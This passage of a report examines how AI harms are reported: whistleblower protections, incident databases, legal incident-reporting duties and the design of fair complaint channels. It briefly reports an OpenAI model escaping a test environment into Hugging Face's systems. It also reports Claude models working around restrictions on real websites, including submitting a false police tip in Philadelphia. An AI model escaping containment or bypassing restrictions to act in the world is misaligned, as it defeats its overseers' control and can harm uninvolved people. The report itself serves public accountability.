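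| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | Open since November 2025; protection against retaliation due from 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to the provider | Breaches of the AI Act, and practices that could endanger rights, health or public trust |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | Danger from a "catastrophic" risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
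| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025; not passed as of August 2026 | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public |

Telling a manager is the quickest route, because the company can correct a fault the same day. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, the company must acknowledge the report within seven days and say within three months what it has done. A worker who reports Declan's platform therefore gets firmer deadlines than Declan, whose appeal the platform need only handle in a "timely" way.

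The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, accepts anonymous reports in any EU language. Workers can follow their case and answer questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But members of the public must give their names and contact details to use the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. The office covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and certain systems that it supervises directly. A worker at a small firm that sells hiring software would normally have to go to a national authority instead. Legal protection starts in August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). AIWI, a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies, notes that some people had protection earlier if the breach also fell under another EU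 law.

SB 53 protects far fewer disclosures. It covers reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself and warnings about "catastrophic" risks, which are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would protect an employee who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A warning that an image generator is making fake nude images of schoolgirls would not count as catastrophic, because each incident harms one girl. California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law, but not those who report harms that are still legal.

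The federal bill would close much of this gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, praise it for covering dangers that are not yet illegal. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under current law, an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection. The bill would also protect someone who reported that hiring software broke federal discrimination law.

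In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several gaps. A worker who reports a danger that breaks no law must show that the danger exists and that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. A company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a weak one. The bill does not protect reports of breaches of state law, which contains most American AI rules, or disclosures to the press, even when every other route has failed. It also offers no reward for coming forward, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes, although staff who report securities fraud may qualify for protection under finance law.

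In June 2026 the bill's sponsors tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Other proposals could weaken existing protections. A House draft from that month would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Whether either would remove SB 53's protection for employees depends on the final wording. In a joint letter with other groups, Transparency International U.S. (2025) opposed accepting whistleblower protections in exchange for blocking state laws, arguing that a right to report violations is of little use if Congress has removed the laws that a company might violate.

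### Two disputes at OpenAI

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Whistleblowers later wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to the federal government. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

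The other dispute is harder to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing fits retaliation, but it would also fit a genuine complaint about her that month.

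A law can decide who loses when the reason for a dismissal is unclear. Under the federal bill, she would have to show only that her warning contributed to her dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a warning, unless the company proves otherwise. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because harm to children from sexual content is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

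Both disputes reached the public through the press, and neither began with someone who had complained about harm. Kokotajlo wanted to warn people about the future dangers of advanced AI. That is a good use of an insider's knowledge, but it does little for people already harmed by existing systems.

### What insiders can and cannot see

Staff can see things that complainants can't, such as test results, error rates and warnings that managers chose not to act on. Sandra Palmen's memo about the Dutch parents drew on this kind of knowledge.

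Workers' objections also depend on their jobs. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, collected 25 protests about AI by US technology workers between 2010 and 2020. Ten were against particular contracts, such as work for the military. The paper distinguishes people who design AI systems from those who supply the data or work under the systems' control, such as drivers for ride-hailing apps. In 2020 British Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands over more than 1,000 dismissals that they blamed on an algorithm. Uber had not accepted their individual complaints. Drivers who lose their living this way know the harm firsthand but can't inspect the algorithm, and the engineers who can may never meet them.

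Harms far from headquarters are the easiest to miss. A partner in one country often got no acknowledgement of its reports until Meta replaced its contact there, because the previous one came from another country and did not understand them. *Meta*, a letter to the company from the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders, raises the concern that the company's moderation could fall hardest on activists who write in underrepresented languages. Worker protests probably give places far from headquarters little attention too. In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's wider archive of technology workers' actions, 84% took place in the US, Canada, Europe or online, though they searched only English-language news, which exaggerates the imbalance.

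An overall error rate can hide these harms even from staff who are looking for them. Suppose moderation software wrongly removes 1% of posts in most languages and 10% of posts in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, and that one post in 1,000 is in Tigrinya. The overall error rate is 1.009%, so close to 1% that nobody at headquarters would notice the difference. The person most likely to notice the problem is a moderator who reads Tigrinya, and platforms often hire such moderators through outside firms. SB 53 would not protect a moderator hired this way who spoke up. The federal bill might not either, since Gitau and colleagues read it as excluding people who work for a company's contractor.

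## What AI incident databases and official incident reports record

Little of what moderators, engineers and complainants know about AI harms becomes public. Researchers and officials who want to know which harms are common rely mostly on three public incident databases, which are compiled mainly from news stories. Harms that no journalist covers are usually missing from all three.

### How an event gets into a database

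The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone through a web form. Most are news articles, though contributors also send legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors check each submission and group reports of the same event into one incident. By mid-2026 they had recorded 1,460 incidents.

A small number of people submit most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, an average of about 40 each. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a March 2025 copy of the database and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they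 ran out of time.

Declan could fill in the form himself, but he would need public evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports that editors rely mainly on public information, such as press reports and legal allegations. His emails to the platform would probably not be enough unless he published them.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection maintained by volunteers around the world, who review entries by hand and add details of what happened afterwards. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Harms that build up slowly and complaints that stay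 in a company's queue do not fit this definition.

The OECD's monitor builds its records from news articles, not from reports that people submit. Software takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news-monitoring service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, far more than the AI Incident Database. But the software looks at articles in a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can become a second incident. The monitor also includes articles about general trends.

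In the OECD monitor, one entry on Meta's wrongful bans covers thousands of closed accounts and describes the people affected only as "Consumers". The page consists mostly of a language model's summary and the model's explanation of why the story counts as an incident.

### Why the number of entries misleads

The editors of the AI Incident Database decide what counts as one event. They recorded the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which affected tens of thousands of families, as a single incident. Richards and her co-authors found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. Ranking harms by number of entries would therefore put the Tesla crashes far above the Dutch affair.

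Paeth and colleagues see no obvious way to fix this. Nobody is sure when the Dutch algorithm first affected decisions, or when the harm to children the state took into care can be said to end. Splitting the affair by family would give each victim a record, but it would hide what the cases had in common. For failures that repeat, such as a chatbot inventing the same kind of fact for thousands of users, the editors have proposed listing "variants" under one incident.

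The number of entries in an incident database can be far from the number of people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three events involving four people remained. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches. Six were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests or stories about many people.

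The researchers then estimated the scale of the problem from OpenAI's published figures, assuming that other chatbots have similar users and make similar mistakes. They put the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Most of these conversations would not have led to an injury, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with the databases, which mainly record deaths and lawsuits. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Chatbots were therefore probably becoming less dangerous to each user, even though the number of incidents was rising.

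### Which harms the databases catch

The appendix to the same paper describes which events are likely to reach a public database, given that some are lost at every stage from noticing a harm to having it accepted.

- **Likely:** sudden, dramatic and new harms that plainly involve AI, in a regulated or fashionable field, to individuals who speak English, have resources and are willing to talk. Examples are a US chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online, and a fatal crash of a driverless car that a regulator investigates.
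- **Less likely:** harms that somebody has documented but that are hard to attribute to AI or that someone has reason to keep quiet. Examples are discrimination that comes out through a lawsuit or an academic survey, and incidents linked to terrorism that governments suppress.
- **Unlikely:** slow, scattered harms to poor or remote people, in unregulated fields, where few records exist. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having described the pattern.

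This is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody has a full list of AI harms to compare with the databases. It fits what is known about them, since all three depend on the press and much of that coverage is in English.

Novelty matters even for harms that the press takes seriously. In October 2023, news broke that students at Westfield High School in New Jersey had shared fake nude images of female classmates. The AI Incident Database's *Adolescent girls* page lists 57 reports on the case. Incidents in the copy of the database that Richards and her co-authors studied had about five reports on average, though the count also depends on contributors' effort. The police never recovered an image, but parents organised, state legislators promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. One victim, aged 14, started a charity and met lawmakers in Washington.

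When classmates make sexual deepfakes of a girl today, her case is less likely to make the news than earlier ones were, because such cases have happened at so many schools. Mengesha and colleagues think that harms this common need to be tracked through surveys and platform data, because there are too many cases to collect one by one.

### How press coverage becomes evidence for policy

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. He still considers news one of the best public sources on AI harms. He is probably right, but journalists' choices about what to cover still shape the data that researchers use to advise governments.

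In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 1,331 incidents involving people under 18, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation made up 447, or a third, and compulsive use made up 79. They warn that this ranking reflects what gets reported, because a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could write about. But their policy roadmap uses the same counts to justify several of its priorities, including consent checks before software can alter a real person's image.

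That recommendation is sensible, and a serious harm can deserve a rule even if it isn't the most common one. But the counts become a problem if officials use them to divide a budget. If, for example, journalists covered one in ten cases of sexual deepfakes and one in 1,000 cases of compulsive use, the 447 deepfake incidents would represent 4,470 children and the 79 compulsive-use incidents would represent 79,000.

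Every account in the collection comes from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, which the researchers call a substantive gap. An adult may describe what happened accurately and still get wrong what mattered to the child. In one case, armed police handcuffed a student near Baltimore after a weapons-detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. A news report can establish those facts, but it may not record whether the student is now afraid to go to school or what the student would want the school to do. The researchers also did not code how each incident came to light, so the paper cannot show whether children's complaints to schools or platforms ever lead to a public record.

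### Who counts as harmed

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, looked for harms that fall on people because of a combination of identities, such as being both young and female. They used a language model to examine 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and identified 1,513 harmed people or groups. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times greater for some combinations of identities, namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

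Politicians are frequent targets of deepfakes, but they are also the people journalists write about most, so a database built from news cannot show which of these explains why political elites are on that list. The study probably undercounts harm to poorer people. An article about a wrongful arrest may give the man's race but not his income, so the researchers could not record his class. The real concentration of harm among poor people of colour could be larger than the study found.

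The study is still useful to people who run reporting channels. A company that checks its results separately for women and for teenagers could find no problem with either group and yet be failing teenage girls.

### What the records say about the response

Databases also hold some information about how companies responded to incidents. The AI Incident Database's editors began tagging companies' responses in 2023, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong, as investigators do after an air accident. Richards and her co-authors examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in their copy of the database and found that only 48 incidents (5%) had a tagged response.

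The editors had wanted the tag to mark official statements in which the company came forward itself, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were of that kind. None of the five gave useful technical detail. Most of the others recorded what victims, politicians or campaigners said, or comments that journalists had got from the company.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation developed and used the AI system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had made or used the system, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. The researchers suggest that having nobody to blame may have pushed parents and legislators to act. Incidents in which a government's system harmed members of the public drew almost no response, even though some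 led to wrongful arrests.

The paper also offers tentative evidence, drawn largely from two Microsoft cases, that companies respond more fully to other organisations than to individuals. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter, and the company published a blog post promising to learn from it. When a later incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month. But according to AIAAIC's records, Microsoft also shut Tay down permanently, so the users arguably got more than a blog post. The two cases also differed in many ways besides who was harmed. The idea is plausible, since organisations have lawyers and press offices, but two cases are not enough to establish it.

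### What victims received

The study of AIAAIC cases by Xiao and colleagues, which appeared at the AI ethics conference AIES in 2025, has firmer numbers on what was done for victims. In an earlier version, they counted removing content or recalling a product as a reform. In the conference version, they more sensibly counted both as remedies. This change raised the share of the 1,060 incidents with a remedy from 15% to 25% and lowered the share with a reform from 28% to 20%.

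Behind the 25% are several quite different outcomes:

- **Removal or recall:** 121 incidents (11%), such as a company deleting harmful images or fixing a car.
- **Punishment:** 114 incidents (11%), nearly all by regulators and other government bodies.
- **Compensation:** 65 incidents (6%), the only outcome in which victims received money or something else of value.

Companies made a public statement in 489 incidents and provided compensation in 53. Some payments were large. DoorDash, a food delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a case over misleading tipping practices, and a background-check company provided $10.5 million in relief to people whose records it got wrong.

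Victims had little part in deciding these outcomes. They acted mainly by suing, which users did in 84 incidents and people who had not used the system did in 27. The girl in the fake picture would belong to the second group, since she did not use the image generator. Many of the lawsuits were unresolved when the study closed, so some victims may have received money since. AIAAIC's volunteers may not have heard about it if the press had stopped covering the cases by then.

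### What companies tell investors

Companies know about incidents that journalists never hear of, so their own publications might fill some of the gaps. In the US, companies that sell shares to the public must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with the incident databases. They merged all three databases, removed duplicates and entries without actual harm, and were left with 9,001 incidents since 2016. For 1,901 of these, a company responsible had filed both before and after the incident.

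The researchers used a lenient test. They sorted harms into 24 broad types and counted an incident as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned the same type of risk, even in a general sentence. Half of the incidents still belonged to a type that the company had not disclosed before the event or in its next filing. Companies reported the specific event for fewer than 2% of incidents.

Whether the filings covered a harm depended heavily on who bore the loss. They covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot made by Google, which Alphabet owns, told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, a risk the filings had not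 disclosed. Companies had also not disclosed the risk in 42% of incidents involving fraud and scams, such as deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims of these scams lose the money, and the law largely shields platforms from having to repay it.

Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents with no matching risk in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although the filings still almost entirely omitted harms to society. The filings were never meant to serve victims, so treating every gap as concealment would be unfair. They also leave out most incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the US regulator. OpenAI, which was not among the filers, appeared in more incidents than any filer except Alphabet.

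### What the law makes companies report

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents to a public authority. These reports should be more reliable than news coverage, because companies must file them whether or not a journalist is interested. But the laws cover only some systems and some harms.

| Law | In force | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | Can the public report? |
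|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Since August 2026, but with doubtful reach until December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days after learning of it; 10 days for a death; two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Only through a separate complaint under Article 85 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets two to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only through the AI Office's separate complaints tool |
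| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, to the same office |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The largest frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably, since the amended Act closely follows California's |

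Article 73 has the widest scope as written, but like the right to an explanation, it depends on the postponed rules that define most high-risk systems. New York's law could also change before it takes effect if Congress passes one of the drafts that would override state AI laws.

The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this excludes many harms that most people would call serious. From December 2027, Article 73 could apply to a case like that of the man whose bank's scoring software confused him with another customer, because credit scoring is a high-risk use. But the software's provider might not have to report the mistake unless it also broke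 a law that protects his rights, such as a ban on discrimination. Declan's case would not qualify, because content moderation is not a high-risk use.

The American laws are narrower still. SB 53 covers harm from the "catastrophic" risks described earlier, death or injury that results when a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or tampers with it, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Unusually, members of the public can report these events, though few will ever have one to report.

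### How the victim gets left out

Under all four laws the company writes the report, and none requires it to include the victim's account or to tell the victim that it has filed a report. By contrast, when a leak of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, EU data protection law normally requires the organisation to tell them as well as the regulator. No similar duty applies when an AI system makes a harmful mistake about someone.

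The deadlines also start only when a company learns of the event. If the bank closes the man's complaint with a standard explanation, the firm that supplied the software may never hear about it, and its deadline may never start. This kind of reporting duty therefore depends on how ordinary complaints are handled. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, though Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

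The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models asks companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, on social media and in incident databases, and to help users and other outsiders report them. This gives victims a possible way to get harms into the official record. It also means that the press's choices about what to cover can influence that record as well as the public databases.

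Outsiders will see little of what these reports contain. Reports under Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. Those who design a reporting system may choose secrecy because it could make companies more candid, but researchers will then go on depending on news stories. Researchers have much better data on vehicle crashes, which companies must report to a regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues count such filings among the few authoritative sources on AI harm.

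### A false tip in Philadelphia

Affected organizations, including police departments, can learn of an incident late even when the company eventually discloses it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

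In one July incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

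Nobody was hurt, so the tip would not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Even if it had been, the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered it, so a company can take weeks to notice what its model has done without missing the deadline. The police had the tip on their own system throughout, but probably had no way of knowing that a model had written it.

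Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing an event that no journalist was likely to find. But the disclosure also shows how much depends on the company. If a model sent a false tip naming a real person and detectives began investigating him, none of these reporting laws would require the company to tell him where the accusation came from.

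## Designing a channel that gives equal attention

A company can comply with all these reporting laws without ever answering the person harmed. Anyone designing a channel for that person has to decide what "equal attention" means, since the phrase has at least three meanings.

Suppose the platform that closed Declan's account closes Ioana's on the same day, over a photograph of her son at the beach. She sells cakes through her page, and English is her third language. She types a two-line appeal on her phone and doesn't attach the photograph.

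Equal attention could mean an equal chance of review. If the platform chose reports by lottery, Declan and Ioana would have the same chance as a man complaining that a filter had discoloured his holiday photos. Nobody could improve their chances by paying or arguing, but the draw would not account for how much each person had lost.

Equal attention could instead mean treating equal harms equally. Declan and Ioana have both lost their customers, so they should have the same chance of a proper decision, and both should come before the man with the orange pictures. But staff see only the reports, and Declan's looks more serious because he describes his losses better.

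Equal attention could also mean giving extra help to people who need it to be understood. A staff member might spend twenty minutes asking Ioana about her case and only five asking Declan about his. The staff time is unequal, but without the extra help the same harm would probably get different results.

No channel can fully satisfy all three. A lottery ignores severity, ranking by severity means reports no longer have an equal chance, and time spent on Ioana is taken from somebody else, who may have lost as much as she has. The most defensible combination is to aim for equal treatment of equal harms, use extra help to achieve it, and draw lots only between reports that look equally serious. Taking equally serious reports in order of arrival would favour people who notice a harm quickly and have time to write about it.

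### What the UN principles ask for

Principle 31 of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights lists eight criteria for complaint systems outside the courts. The first seven apply to any such system, and the eighth applies to those that companies help to run. Shift's *Pillar 3* reproduces the principle with its official commentary.

| Criterion | What the channel needs | What that could mean for Ioana |
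|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The trust of its users, and a process that neither side can interfere with | The team that built the classifier does not decide her appeal |
| Accessible | Users who know about it, and help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal | She can appeal in her own language |
| Predictable | A known procedure, with a time frame for each stage | She knows when to expect a decision |
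| Equitable | Reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | She can see the photograph and the rule it supposedly broke |
| Transparent | Progress reports for the parties, and public information about performance | She can look up how often such appeals succeed |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes in line with international human rights | The platform protects her privacy and does not treat a software score as proof of a crime |
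| A source of continuous learning | Regular analysis of patterns and causes | Her case and Declan's lead someone to test the classifier on family photographs |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Consultation with users on the design, and a preference for agreed solutions | People who have lost accounts help to test the form |

The commentary adds that a company cannot legitimately decide a complaint against itself alone. If the two sides cannot agree, an independent third party should decide. An appeal that ends inside the platform does not meet this standard. The EU's dispute bodies meet it only in part, because the platform can ignore their rulings. The UN's human rights office also recommends the criteria to technology companies in *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2021).

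The criteria would suit a mine that receives a few hundred complaints a year. They do not say which complaint to read first when staff cannot read them all. Wei and Heim's framework for AI incident reporting has the same gap. It describes a reporting system along seven dimensions:

1. Its goal, either learning or accountability.
2. Who sends reports and who receives them.
3. The type of incident, which may concern safety, rights or security.
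4. How far the harm has gone, from a hazard to a near miss to actual harm.
5. Whether the law requires people to report.
6. Who knows the reporter's identity.
7. What the recipient does with the report, such as sharing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

These dimensions cover many of the choices below, but not triage or help with writing a report. Both matter less when the reporters are companies or trained staff, as in several of the systems Wei and Heim studied.

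### Who may report

People usually complain to whoever is closest to them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A job applicant will therefore write to the employer rather than to the firm that made the screening software, so the employer should be required to pass the report on. Another solution is a single entry point, such as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each one to the right agency.

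Other people sometimes notice a harm that the person harmed does not. In an example from Dai and colleagues, someone reports that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The partner may see nothing wrong. Organisations can also notice what individuals miss, as the Eindhoven parents' lawyer did when she compared their files.

Accepting reports from anyone brings more noise and more helpers with their own interests, such as credit repair firms. A channel could let anyone report a fault but ask for the harmed person's agreement, if they can give it, before acting on their behalf.

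The best evidence that reports from ordinary people add something comes from drug side effects. EU law requires countries to let patients report these directly, and Härmark, Raine and colleagues (2016) conclude that patients make an important contribution to finding new ones. Researchers look for a "signal", a reaction that people report unusually often for one drug. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

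ratio = share of reports about this drug that mention the reaction ÷ share of reports about other drugs that mention it

If 10% of reports about one drug mention dizziness, against 2% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is five. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects every reaction to the drug equally.

The UK's Yellow Card scheme has accepted reports from patients since 2005. Hazell, Cornelius and colleagues (2013), in *How do patients contribute to signal detection?*, analysed two years of its data, with 5,180 reports from patients and 20,949 from health professionals. The professionals' signals more often concerned serious reactions (48% against 28.5%), and McLernon found that professionals report more reactions that threaten life or lead to hospital admission. But pooling the two sets produced 508 signals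 that appeared in neither set alone, and 47 of these concerned serious reactions missing from the drug's official description. Pooling also hid 278 signals that appeared in one set, including 12 potentially serious ones that were missing from the description. Hazell and colleagues suggest analysing the two sets both together and separately.

A company could do the same with reports about its AI system, because a fault that mainly affects one group may not be visible in the total. The comparison is limited, though, because patients can read the drug's name on the packet, while a rejected applicant may not know that any software was involved.

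### Anonymity

Fear of being identified is a main reason people do not report, according to Wei and Heim, but anonymous reports are less reliable and harder to follow up. Aviation has a good compromise. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics in the US can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts know who sent a report while they are working on it and can phone with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, remove all identifying details and destroy the original.

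The FAA also will not fine reporters or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days and have had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

An AI company could offer something similar to a moderator or engineer who reports a fault. This would not work for Ioana, because the platform cannot reopen an account without knowing whose it is. But other staff can check her identity and keep it from the person who judges her photograph.

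### Guided questions, free text and help

A form with a fixed menu will miss any harm that its designers did not expect. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) scans travellers' faces at airport checkpoints, but its complaint form had no category for facial recognition. A government privacy board found 97 complaints about the scans between May 2023 and February 2024, while the TSA receives about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) collected 864 responses to a survey about the scans between 2023 and June 2025. They ran it for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI and publicised the survey widely, so the responses cannot show how common the problems are, but they do suggest that the 97 complaints were a poor measure of discontent.

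The survey combined set questions with open text boxes. Researchers sorted the text responses by hand without seeing the respondents' age, race or gender. Ten people wrote that the cameras faced the queue, so travellers who had refused a scan could still appear in other people's pictures, a problem that a designer would be unlikely to include in a list of set answers. O'Donovan (2022), in *Identifying and managing adverse drug reactions*, similarly found that the free text in patients' Yellow Card reports was valuable and that researchers had underused it.

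An advantage of guided questions is that they ask everyone for the date, the evidence and the remedy they want, which better-off bank customers tend to give without prompting. A good form could therefore start with an open question and then ask for whatever is missing. Its list of categories should include "none of these", and if many people choose that option, the list needs a new category.

Some people will need more help than a form can give. Staff could take reports by telephone, or a language model could interview people in their own language. The bank complaints suggest that clearer writing raises the chance of relief. For disputed cases, an adviser from outside the company is better because the company's own staff have an interest in the outcome.

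The Algorithmic Justice League has worked on the harder problem of how people can tell that an algorithm harmed them and prove it. One of its examples is a teacher who loses her job after an automated assessment gives her a low rating. Its Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms project set out to design tools for reporting harms and for passing each report to the right person, such as a journalist, lawyer, community organiser or technologist. On its own form, the group promises to reply within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 hours at weekends. A group like this can help people find allies, but it has no power to decide their cases.

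### Which reports to read first

An invented example shows how much the triage rule matters. A company receives 1,000 reports a week, 100 of them about severe harm. Half of all reports, including half of the severe ones, come from people like Declan, who document their cases well, and the rest come from people like Ioana. Staff can review 200 reports a week. The table compares four triage rules.

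| Triage rule | Severe cases reached | From people who document well | From people who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Severity score | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Severity score with follow-up questions | 64 | 34 | 30 |
| Severity score, with 40 places for cases raised by the press or politicians | 52 | 32 to 36 | 16 to 20 |

If staff take reports in order of arrival, they review one in five reports, and so one in five of the severe ones. The backlog also grows by 800 reports a week. After ten weeks it reaches 8,000 reports, which is 40 weeks' work.

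Now suppose software scores each report for severity and flags 200 for review. It catches 80% of the well-documented severe cases and 40% of the other severe cases. Staff review three times as many severe cases as before, but Declan's chance of review is twice Ioana's.

The score is biased against people like Ioana, but 20 of them get a review, compared with 10 under order of arrival. Going back to order of arrival would make the chance of a review equal for the two groups and lower it for both. Only the 900 people with less serious problems lose from the score, as their chance of a review falls from 20% to about 16%.

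The company could instead ask follow-up questions when a report is short or unclear. Suppose this takes as much staff time as 30 reviews, and the score then flags 70% of poorly documented severe cases instead of 40%. The score still flags 200 reports, and 75 of them are now severe. Staff have time to review only 170, so they reach about 64 severe cases, 34 from one group and 30 from the other.

The total rises by only four, but the gap between the groups falls from 20 to four. Ten more severe cases from people who document badly get a review, and six fewer from people who document well. That is a real loss for those six, though they had been ahead mainly because of their paperwork. The company would reach fewer severe cases than with the score alone if the questions raised the 40% to less than about 61%, or took the time of more than 40 reviews.

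All this depends on percentages that a real company would not know at first. To estimate them, staff have to review some of the reports that were not selected by score, and those reviews also use up places.

### Deadlines and human review

Two analysts screen every report to the aviation system within five working days. They group reports about the same event and decide which ones need full analysis. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. In 2023 they handled 106,087 reports, or about 408 per working day.

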